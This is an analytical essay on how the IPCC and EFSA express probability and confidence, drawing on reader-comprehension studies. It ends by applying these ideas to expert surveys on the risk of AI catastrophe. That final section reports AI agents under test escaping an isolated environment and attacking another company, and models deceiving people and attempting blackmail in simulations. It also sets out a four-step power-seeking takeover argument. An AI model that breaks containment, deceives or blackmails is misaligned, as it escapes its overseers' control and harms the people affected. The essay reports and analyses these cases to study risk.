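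It is also unclear what the experts were at least 66% sure of. They may have meant that birds suffer at densities above 11, or that birds don't suffer from lack of space at 11 or below. The summary describes 11 as the maximum density above which the harms occur, which could mean either. If the harm begins at 8, the first claim is true and the second is false, and a legal limit of 11 would not protect the birds. EFSA's test for a well-defined question should have exposed the ambiguity, since an experiment that settled one claim might not settle the other.

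The summary repeats the 11 kg limit near the end, in a list of urgent recommendations, but without the 66–100%. Other limits in the summary have no probability, including those for ammonia (at most 15 parts per million), lighting (at least 20 lux) and the birds' growth (at most 50 grams a day). Nielsen and colleagues made no specific recommendation for carbon dioxide and dust because evidence was lacking. An official reading the summary can't tell whether the experts were practically certain of the ammonia limit or hadn't put a probability on it. Readers face a similar problem when the IPCC writes "likely" without a confidence rating, but the IPCC has a rule for what the missing rating means.

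### Whether the ratings were right

Counting terms can show that two teams treated similar evidence differently, but not which team was right. Authors could follow the rules perfectly and still be overconfident. To test for overconfidence, someone would have to collect many findings with stated probabilities, wait for the outcomes, and compare how often the findings held with the probabilities given. Nobody seems to have published such a test of the IPCC's likelihoods or EFSA's probabilities.

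Overlapping ranges would make the test less informative. Suppose forty unrelated findings, all rated "likely", turn out to be true. On EFSA's scale, "likely" means a probability of at most 90%, so the chance of all forty being true would be under 2%, and the result would suggest excessive caution. On the IPCC's scale it would not, because "likely" includes probabilities up to 100%. The 66–100% range in the chicken opinion has the same limitation. Testing such ranges can reveal overconfidence but not excessive caution, which is the fault that the ConservationBytes researchers suspected.

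Findings with a confidence level but no likelihood are even harder to test, because the IPCC doesn't say how often a "high confidence" finding should be true. One could test whether the levels are in the right order by checking whether later reports uphold "high confidence" findings more often than "medium confidence" ones. But later authors may also uphold a finding because they repeat the same mistake.

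Many findings could not be included in either test. Some are about the year 2100, or apply only under an emissions path that the world may not follow. The claim about African farming was for 2020, which has passed, but no harvest could have disproved the statement that yields "could be reduced by up to 50%".

Some indirect evidence suggests that groups may understate uncertainty when they reach a shared answer through discussion. The InterAcademy Council cited studies in which informal ways of eliciting probabilities, especially those meant to produce a consensus, gave less weight to extreme outcomes than formal questioning did. The Council recommended formal questioning for key results where practical. The chicken experts used formal questioning to estimate how density affects sores and walking, but they apparently reached the "66–100%" through group discussion.

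## How readers understand probability and confidence statements

An official can misunderstand the words a panel uses to express a probability, even when the probability is sound. Psychologists have tested this most thoroughly for the IPCC's likelihood terms.

### What readers take "very likely" to mean

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that seemed to fit. One group saw only the sentences. A second could click a button at any time to see the IPCC's table of definitions. A third saw the IPCC's numerical range printed beside each term, and a fourth saw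 a narrower range that fell within the IPCC's.

Few people in the first two groups understood the terms as the IPCC defines them. Across the four main terms, only 6% of the ranges given by readers without the table lay entirely inside the IPCC's range, and the table raised this to only about 14%. The test is strict, since anyone who took "very likely" to mean 85–95% would fail it. But about half the readers in each group placed "very unlikely" entirely above 10%, which is a clear misunderstanding.

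| Term | IPCC definition in 2007 | Median estimate, no numbers in the text | Median estimate, range printed beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers' estimates were too close to 50%, so the words made large risks sound smaller and small risks sound larger. When the text gave no numbers, the typical reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Ministers who read it that way, and who would pay for flood defences only at a probability of 80% or more, would wrongly refuse to pay when told that a flood was "very likely".

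Printing the ranges reduced the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%, and the share of readers who put at least one pair of terms in the wrong order from 64% to 50%. The results were still poor, with at least half the readers who saw a range below 10% beside "very unlikely" giving estimates that averaged 17% or more.

Budescu and colleagues rewrote four of the sentences to balance the number of positive and negative terms. This produced double negatives that may have confused people, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not" become more frequent. Anyone who lost track of the "not" would have given far too high a figure. Such confusion probably doesn't explain much of the result, because two of the three "very unlikely" sentences had no double negative, and the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

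The group shown narrower ranges is the most relevant to EFSA, because its range for "very likely" was 5 percentage points wide, as is EFSA's (90–95%). The group's range for "very unlikely" was also 5 points wide, and its ranges for the other terms were 10 points wide. These readers' own ranges for "very likely" were typically 11 points wide, compared with 23 points in the group that saw the IPCC's ranges. They also stayed inside the IPCC's definitions more often (39% of cases, compared with 22%).

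Part of that second gain is arithmetic. Suppose two readers each widen the range they see by two percentage points at each end. One sees 92–97% and answers 90–99%, which fits the IPCC's definition of "very likely". The other sees 90–100% and answers 88–100%, which does not. The narrower answers are better evidence that readers notice how precise a printed range is. Printing a narrower range can therefore show readers that experts are surer of one probability than another, though only 91 people took part in the two groups that saw numbers.

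Readers also gave "likely" higher probabilities in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suspect that the vagueness of the first event affected how people read the probability, and advise using words like "likely" mainly for precisely defined events. This supports EFSA's demand for a well-defined question, but the events also differ in other ways, such as how serious they sound.

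### The same test in 17 languages

The Illinois volunteers were a small group from one American campus. Budescu later repeated the experiment with several colleagues in 25 samples and 17 languages, and collected almost 11,000 usable responses. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), a paper for an IPCC meeting in Oslo, reports that people in every sample took the IPCC's terms to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. People who saw a numerical range beside every term came closer to the definitions, distinguished better between the terms, and agreed more across languages than people who were given the IPCC's table.

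This result supports EFSA's practice of always printing the range. It is not evidence for or against rating confidence as well, because the IPCC could print "very likely (90–100%)" and still keep both its likelihood and confidence scales.

The IPCC could also change the definitions of its probability terms. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, developed a method for basing definitions on how people already use the words. As Budescu describes it, they asked Americans what numbers they associated with four of the IPCC's terms in daily life, and chose the boundaries that gave the most agreement. They then applied the new boundaries to the answers British and Australian readers gave about IPCC sentences. About 40% of the answers fell within the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

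Budescu concludes that the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much too narrow and extreme. But readers' answers are more likely to fall within wider ranges simply because they are wider, and such ranges give readers less information. If "very likely" started at 80%, authors who were 95% sure would need another term to say so. Even under the new definitions, about 60% of the answers were wrong.

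Readers would probably misunderstand EFSA's terms more often than the IPCC's if someone quoted them without their numbers. The IPCC defines "very likely" as 90–100% and EFSA defines it as 90–95%, so a reader who thinks it means 86% is just outside both ranges, while a reader who thinks it means 97% is outside only EFSA's. EFSA's narrower definitions can work only if the range is given with the term.

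EFSA now tells its communicators to put the number first, as in "66–90% certain (likely)", whereas its 2018 guidance put the word first. It says the new order leads to more consistent understanding. EFSA also tells its experts not to attach a verbal term to a range that isn't in its table. An expert who settles on 70–85%, for example, should write only the numbers.

Some IPCC authors saw no need to change. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that N. H. Ravindranath, who helped to draft the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, said policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had "raised any serious objection". Budescu's experiments suggest that the lack of objections is weak evidence that policymakers understood. Someone who thinks "very unlikely" means 33% has no reason to object without knowing that the IPCC means less than 10%. However, the experiments tested members of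 the public, and delegates who negotiate a summary line by line may know the definitions much better.

A different worry is that numbers make experts' guesses look more exact than they are. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, describes survey experiments on national security professionals. People in that field often justify vague wording by saying that too much precision could bias decisions. The researchers report that their findings on decision-makers contradict the conventional wisdom.

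### Whether readers keep confidence apart from likelihood

The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of 66–100%, whether confidence is medium or high. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) tested whether IPCC authors read it that way. They sent an online survey to experts working on the Sixth Assessment Report and its special reports, and 346 opened it, although many skipped questions. They asked respondents to give the range of probabilities that best represented "likely" and "very unlikely", each with medium and with high confidence, both as bare terms and in sentences from IPCC reports.

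The experts gave wider ranges when the term came with medium confidence, and when it appeared in a sentence rather than on its own. Their answers agreed only partly with the IPCC's definitions, although in every main discipline between 64% and 87% of those who answered said they were familiar or very familiar with the IPCC's guidance on confidence.

This response was sensible in one way, because a middling basis for a probability is a good reason to allow for a wider range of probabilities. But the experts were changing the meaning of one scale in response to the other, which the IPCC's rules don't provide for. EFSA avoids this problem because its experts choose the range themselves and give readers no second rating to adjust it by.

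The finding only partly supports the fear that readers will count weak evidence twice. A reader who takes "likely, high confidence" to mean 66–90% might widen that range to 55–90% or to 66–97% on seeing "likely, medium confidence" instead. Only the first change would make her less willing to act on the statement.

The survey also shows that "medium confidence" reflects evidence more than agreement. When Kause and colleagues asked the experts to choose confidence levels for different combinations of the two, the levels they chose rose more steeply with evidence than with agreement. The experts refused to choose in 14% of cases when the evidence was robust but agreement was low, compared with 3% when both ratings were at the top. Readers who care mainly about how far experts disagree would therefore do better with the separate rating of agreement, which the summaries usually leave out.

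### Three meanings of confidence

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser think the word "confidence" covers too much. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide it into three attributes. The importer's two pepper experts, who both gave a 10% chance of salmonella, differ on all of them:

| Attribute | What it describes | Newcomer | Veteran |
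|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of available evidence | How far the judgement rests on evidence about this case and not on prior assumptions | Mostly assumption | Years of tests |
| Range of reasonable opinion | How far apart the plausible answers are | Wide | Narrow |
| Responsiveness to new information | How much further study could change the judgement | One bad batch moves 10% to 18% | One bad batch moves 10% to 10.1% |

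The attributes often go together, but they don't have to. Suppose a historian must judge whether a ship was carrying explosives when it sank, and every record has since burned. Her evidence is poor and no more will turn up, so a government gains nothing by waiting. "Low confidence" would describe both her judgement and the newcomer's, but the government should pay for more research only in the newcomer's case.

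Friedman and Zeckhauser tested the three attributes in two survey experiments. For the first, they recruited national security professionals through the National War College in Washington, and they thank 223 officials for volunteering. Each attribute had a distinct influence on how these professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. For the second, they recruited people with no special training through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. These participants made political forecasts and could consistently tell the three attributes apart.

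These results count against the idea that separate information about evidence only confuses readers, since officials can use it and even beginners can supply it. The results give less support to the IPCC's scale, because it combines several attributes in one word. A reader who could make good use of three separate descriptions can't recover them from "medium confidence". People may also handle such distinctions better in a survey that draws attention to them than when reading a long summary.

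Friedman and Zeckhauser also describe a case in which a president apparently distinguished likelihood from confidence. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then CIA director, briefed George W. Bush about a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. By Hayden's account, he had no doubt that it was part of a weapons programme, but he could not find the programme's other parts, so he reported that conclusion with "low confidence". Bush replied that his policy allowed a pre-emptive attack only against an imminent threat, that low confidence made an attack very hard to justify, and that the United States would not strike.

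An EFSA panel in Hayden's position might have reported a probability of 95%, lowered slightly to account for the missing evidence. The president would then have learned that the experts were nearly certain, but not how little evidence they had. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that many people think it wrong to cause harm without concrete evidence. An official who shares that view needs to know about the evidence as well as the probability. However, the case rests on one man's recollection, and the requirement of an imminent threat may have mattered more than the confidence rating.

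### Direct and indirect uncertainty

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describe the difference between the two kinds of information in general terms. Direct uncertainty is about the fact, number or hypothesis itself, and experts can express it as a probability or a range. Indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the knowledge behind a claim, and experts usually express it as a list of caveats or a rating. In a criminal trial, the probability that the accused is guilty expresses direct uncertainty. Doubts about whether the forensic expert is competent are indirect.

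The IPCC's likelihood terms express direct uncertainty, and its confidence levels express indirect uncertainty. EFSA's experts consider both kinds but report them as one probability.

Van der Bles and colleagues also use the example of a coin that someone has tossed and covered. The probability of heads is 50%, unless the person who supplied the coin is a trickster and the coin has two heads. They think such doubts are hard to reduce to a number, but EFSA would ask the expert to try. If she thinks two heads and two tails are equally probable tricks, her answer is still 50%, and readers can't tell from that figure that she suspects a trick, just as they couldn't tell Keynes's two urns apart.

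A rating of the evidence can mislead people too. The International Agency for Research on Cancer places processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because it considers the evidence that each causes cancer equally strong. The category does not show how much cancer each one causes. Van der Bles and colleagues report that this has caused considerable public confusion. A reader who sees "high confidence" beside a minor effect could similarly think the effect is large.

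Caveats that stand apart from a claim are also easy to remove. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The official Butler Review later found that the dossier had not made clear enough the intelligence staff's warnings about the limits of their evidence. If the staff had stated a probability that already allowed for those limits, it would have conveyed some of their doubt even without the caveats, though the government could have left out the probability too.

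### Trust and EFSA's audience research

EFSA expects openness about uncertainty to increase public trust. Lofstedt and Bouder (2017) questioned this in *Evidence based Uncertainty analysis*, a critical commentary based partly on 51 interviews with policymakers and regulators. They wrote that some experiments had found no such benefit and others had found that openness reduced trust. They also warned that opponents of a decision could misuse a list of its uncertainties. They did not recommend secrecy, and thought Britain's agriculture ministry would have lost less trust over mad cow disease if it had been more open about what scientists didn't know.

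Two years later, Van der Bles and colleagues reviewed the research on communicating gaps in knowledge, which they called limited. They found some evidence that stating uncertainty need not put people off, although the effect varied with the audience and the format. These findings don't favour either EFSA's format or the IPCC's, since both state uncertainty openly. Lofstedt and Bouder cite earlier research suggesting that nearly a quarter of Americans may have trouble with numbers. That is a bigger problem for EFSA's format, which depends on numbers more than the IPCC's does.

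EFSA studied its own audiences through focus groups it commissioned in 2016 and an online survey in several languages in 2017. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) used both studies to advise EFSA's communicators in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. The studies covered four of the eight ways an EFSA assessment can express uncertainty. They gave some indication of whether people found the information useful, which messages they understood or preferred, and how language, culture and profession affected their answers.

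Hart and colleagues warn that both studies had weaknesses in design and execution, and that some of their own advice rests on judgement because nobody had done the research. Lofstedt and Bouder note that when surveys ask people whether they want more information about uncertainty, they tend to say yes because they don't want to seem ignorant. These answers may be weak evidence of whether people would understand the information.

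EFSA's advice brings some indirect uncertainty back into its format. For readers with some knowledge of the subject, communicators should describe a few examples of the evidence and its weaknesses before giving the probability. They should then state that the experts have already taken those weaknesses into account. For the oat drinks, this might read:

> The experts had three surveys of diets and toxin levels, all from before 2025. They took the age of the surveys into account. They are 66–90% certain (likely) that mean intake exceeded 2 micrograms per kilogram per day in 2025, assuming that the new enzyme treatment left toxin levels unchanged.

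The second sentence is meant to stop readers from lowering the probability again because the surveys are old. EFSA offers no evidence that the sentence does this, but an IPCC finding has no comparable sentence.

Readers with less knowledge get only the probability and a statement of what it refers to. Most EFSA assessments have no plain-language version. According to Hart and colleagues, EFSA publishes over 500 assessments and reports a year and produces supporting material, such as news stories, for about a tenth of them.

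### Comparing the complete formats

None of these experiments compared readers of a complete EFSA conclusion with readers of a complete IPCC finding on the same question. Budescu and colleagues varied the numbers but not the confidence ratings. Kause and colleagues varied the ratings, but their readers were people who had written IPCC reports. Friedman and Zeckhauser studied attributes of confidence that neither EFSA nor the IPCC reports separately.

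EFSA's format differs from the IPCC's in both printing numbers and omitting the confidence rating, so a fair comparison would have to separate the effects of these two differences. Researchers could give four groups of officials the finding about oat drinks as "likely", "66–90%", "likely, medium confidence" or "66–90%, medium confidence". They could then ask the officials to estimate the probability and to say whether they would restrict the product and how much they would pay for new tests. If adding "medium confidence" to "66–90%" lowered the officials' estimates, EFSA would be right to fear that readers count weak evidence twice. If it did not change their estimates but made them willing to pay more for tests, the IPCC would have a good reason to keep its second scale.

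A fifth group could read the range with a sentence explaining why it is so wide, to test whether a rating adds anything once readers know the reason for the doubt. Hart and colleagues also want research on whether different formats lead to different decisions, including studies with the officials who make those decisions.

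## What experts say about the probability of AI catastrophe, and on what evidence

Surveys about AI catastrophe nearly always ask for a single probability. Different groups' median answers for a catastrophe before 2100 range from 0.12% to 25%. Part of that gap comes from differences in who answered and how the question defined a catastrophe, so the figures are hard to interpret without knowing both.

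### The AI researchers' survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Researchers answered its fourth survey in December 2024, and it published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal in 2023. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

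The main question was how probable it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts also pooled 1,489 people's answers to three versions of the question. Of these people, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The question is broad because it includes "disempowerment". A researcher who thinks AI will almost certainly never kill everyone could still answer 20% if she thinks there is about that much chance of people permanently losing control of their future. The main question also has no end date, so it covers 2500 as well as 2050.

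Nobody knows how the other 90% would have answered. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew on. It also warns that even experts may misjudge a risk with no precedent.

AI Impacts ran the previous survey in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents and a response rate of about 15% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of those researchers answered the main question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median then doubled in fourteen months, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

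The 2023 results also show how much wording matters. In the peer-reviewed version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a median of 5% for every version of the question except one, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI and had a median of 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the group's median for the narrower outcome was twice its median for the broader one.

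*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects of this kind among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. In another example, from the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2098.

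Critics have also objected to the survey's subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the interest in extinction to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. It reports the complaint that speculation about the future distracts people from present harms such as discrimination. Because this objection is about priorities, many researchers may share it and still give a 10% chance of disaster. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. Researchers who worry most about something else, such as deepfakes, could still give disaster that 10% chance.

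### Forecasts with a fixed definition and date

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks narrower questions. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, today roughly 800 million people, within five years. It first used this definition in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 experts in various fields and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer figures from a standing panel of AI experts, who answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. This time the Institute asked them to suppose that AI progress up to 2030 would be slow or rapid. In the slow case AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

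| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts on AI, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2026 figures don't show whether experts have become more or less worried since 2022, because they are conditional on how fast AI progresses. Calculating an overall probability also requires the chance of rapid progress. If rapid progress had a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance, a rough estimate for 2100 would be 4%. If rapid progress had a 60% chance, the estimate would be about 7%. Both estimates leave out the cases between rapid and slow progress.

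In the tournament, participants argued in teams and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* reports that the organisers expected the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to make the two groups' estimates converge, but for most risks this didn't happen. For extinction, which the Institute defined as a population below 5,000, the median estimates for 2100 were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. One participant later wrote that some people had made little effort. The participant also suspected that others had treated 10%, a figure mentioned in the background material, as the most pessimistic answer they could respectably give.

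Estimates of the probability of catastrophe depend heavily on how much harm counts as one. The 2026 panel also estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the general public. If such an event occurs, the experts think it has a one in four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives a probability of about 15% by that year.

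Another group of experts gave much higher probabilities of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds of questions, which 272 experts completed in late 2025. They thought that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. They are probably not independent, and the list included gradual harms such as unemployment, which would not count as a single event for the Institute's panel. The study's threshold of a million deaths is also far below the panel's 800 million, so the two results are not directly comparable.

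### A long argument that changed few minds

Longer discussion might not have brought the experts and superforecasters in the tournament much closer together. In April and May 2023 the Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were "concerned", all of them experts in the subject, and 11 were "sceptical", mainly superforecasters. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. After weeks of reading and discussion, the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither group had moved much towards the other. The Institute published the results in 2024.

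The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between the two groups by about one point. Most of the disagreement was therefore about matters that neither group expected to learn much about within a few years. The groups were closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the disagreement about 2100 therefore seems to be about how fast things will happen.

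A confidence rating would not describe this well. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's terms, the range of reasonable opinion is very wide, but responsiveness to new information is low, at least until 2030. "Low confidence" fits the wide range of opinion, but it would wrongly suggest to many officials that they should wait for more research.

### Estimates from people who chose to speak

The highest figures come from people selected for their interest in the subject. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential risk gave extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before the speakers began. The organisers had added a phrase about "unimpeded" AI development to the AI Impacts question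 and had offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank space.

Individual estimates often lack a date or include a condition. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without saying by when. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving spoke in an interview series by the non-profit Palisade Research, which acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

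Even a careful estimate can change as people repeat it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade". The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which would shorten the period from ten years to about four.

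Selection can also lower the figures. People who expect AI to end badly may be less likely to go into AI research. The review of forecasting methods mentioned above also warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The result is poor evidence that 10% is right, because these models learn from text that people wrote, which probably includes discussion of the surveys themselves.

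### What the estimates rest on

Experts on AI catastrophe draw on the observed behaviour of AI systems, theoretical arguments, and reference classes (groups of past cases that seem similar). A confidence rating would have to account for all three, and they differ greatly in strength.

The most solid evidence is observed behaviour. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test scored them, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research (summarised in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). Researchers have also observed models deceiving people and attempting blackmail in simulations. These cases show that AI systems will sometimes break rules to complete a task and that a developer can fail to contain them, but they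 can't show whether much more capable systems would try to take power, or whether people could stop them. Financial Express's *‘AI could kill all humans’* rightly cautions that behaviour in controlled experiments doesn't show that today's systems pose an immediate threat of extinction.

Such evidence should change people's probabilities, but it won't necessarily bring them closer together. Suppose the sceptics and the concerned group agree that an incident like the July attack is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By the rules of probability, the sceptics should then go from 0.12% to 0.24% and the concerned group from 20% to 33%. The same evidence would widen the gap between them from about 20 percentage points to about 33. The sceptics would need about eight independent pieces of evidence of that strength to reach the concerned group's original 20%.

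For many people, the starting point comes from a theoretical argument with four steps. Developers build systems that are more capable than people and let them act on their own. Some of these systems pursue goals that nobody intended. Since money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal, the systems try to secure them. People then fail to stop them. Someone who gives each step a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at 41% for all four, while someone who gives each step 40% arrives at less than 3%. A twofold difference at each step therefore produces a sixteenfold difference in the conclusion. Neither figure is the total risk, since AI could also cause a catastrophe in other ways, for example if people used it to make a biological weapon.

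The argument shows how something that has never happened could happen, which no record of past events can do, but it offers no way to measure the probability of any step. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) rightly notes that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of, though this doesn't justify giving a high probability.

Reference classes can supply a probability of AI catastrophe, but the number depends on which class is chosen. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the probability of disaster in the next case as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of disasters so far and *n* is the number of cases. No technology has yet killed a tenth of humanity within five years, so *s* is 0. If AI belongs with 20 technologies that transformed society, the rule gives 1/22, or about 4.5%. If it belongs with 2,000 important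 inventions, the rule gives about 0.05%. Those who are more worried may prefer a different comparison, such as what happened to other animals when humans became the most capable species. The past cases in each class are real, but no data can show which class AI belongs to. Human records also can't include a human extinction, because nobody would survive to record it.

### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable

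The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can derive a probability from past frequencies, from a well-tested theory, or from personal judgement. Insurers use frequencies, and astronomers can use the laws of motion to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. They say AI catastrophe has no suitable reference class and no comparably reliable theory, so forecasters have only their judgement, and putting a number on it gives a guess more authority than it deserves.

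They also don't think a superforecaster's good record helps much, because the usual scoring rules give only small penalties for mistakes about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 events whose real probability is one in 10,000. Probably none of them will happen. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, the average penalty would then be 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. The forecaster would get an almost perfect score despite overstating every risk by a factor of 100. A government therefore can't use a record like this to decide whether to believe an estimate of 0.12% or one of 12%.

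Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that experts' feeling that the risk is about 10% is not such a reason. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

The best reply is the one Benford and colleagues give to officials who prefer words to numbers. A government that ignores the numbers still has to decide what to do, and its decision implies a view of the risk. Doing nothing about AI is sensible only if the risk is small or the available measures would not reduce it.

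How strong this reply is depends on the policy. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of existential catastrophe before 2100. It would reduce the risk by 0.06 percentage points on the sceptics' figure and by 10 points on the concerned group's. A government that thinks the measure is worth adopting for a reduction of 0.05 points can go ahead without settling the dispute, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. If it would need a reduction of one point, its decision depends on which group it believes, and ignoring the numbers won't change that. But publishing only a median would also mislead the government, because it would hide the disagreement between the groups. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a strong case against calculating policy from one headline figure, but a weaker case against showing officials the whole spread and the reasons for it.

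Forecasters can also build a record on AI questions whose answers will become known. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Institute did not count this because the models had already been released. A record on such questions may show who understands AI policy or AI progress, but it can't directly test anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

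### How official reports and developers describe the risk

Official bodies and companies rarely publish a probability of catastrophe. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 is the closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and some 30 governments backed it. The report describes how loss of control over AI might come about and says that experts disagree about how likely it is, but it gives neither a probability of its own nor a confidence rating on a defined scale. A minister reading it therefore cannot tell whether the two sides put the probability at 1% and 3% or at 0.1% and 50%.

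Developers tend to rate one model at a time. In the system card published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic rates risk as "low". By itself, the word could mean a probability of one in 100 or one in a million. It also doesn't show how confident Anthropic is, because the rating could be based on thorough testing that found little to worry about or merely on a failure to find a problem.

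Someone can rate the risk from a present model as "low" and still be greatly alarmed about the future. Hubinger, who gave the figure of more than 10% within a decade, also said that the risk from the models available today remains low. The Financial Express points out that the 10% was his personal view, not Anthropic's. Quoting only one of these statements as "what Anthropic thinks about the risk" would be very misleading.

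Ratings for single models also leave out how risks add up across models, and readers can't work out the total from "low" without a number. Suppose "low" means a one in 1,000 chance that a given model contributes to a catastrophe, and developers release 50 such models. If the risks are independent, the total is about 4.9%, close to the researchers' median in 2023. If "low" means one in 100,000, the total is about 0.05%, which is below even the sceptics' figure.

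Anthropic also publishes longer risk reports. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists editions from February and August 2026, and cites a redacted version of the August one. Companies may have good reasons to withhold details, such as security weaknesses an attacker could use. But the IPCC's confidence ratings depend on a traceable account that outsiders can read, and EFSA's probabilities depend on a documented list of uncertainties. When a company removes part of the evidence, outside readers have to take its rating partly on trust.

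## AI catastrophe judgements written in each format

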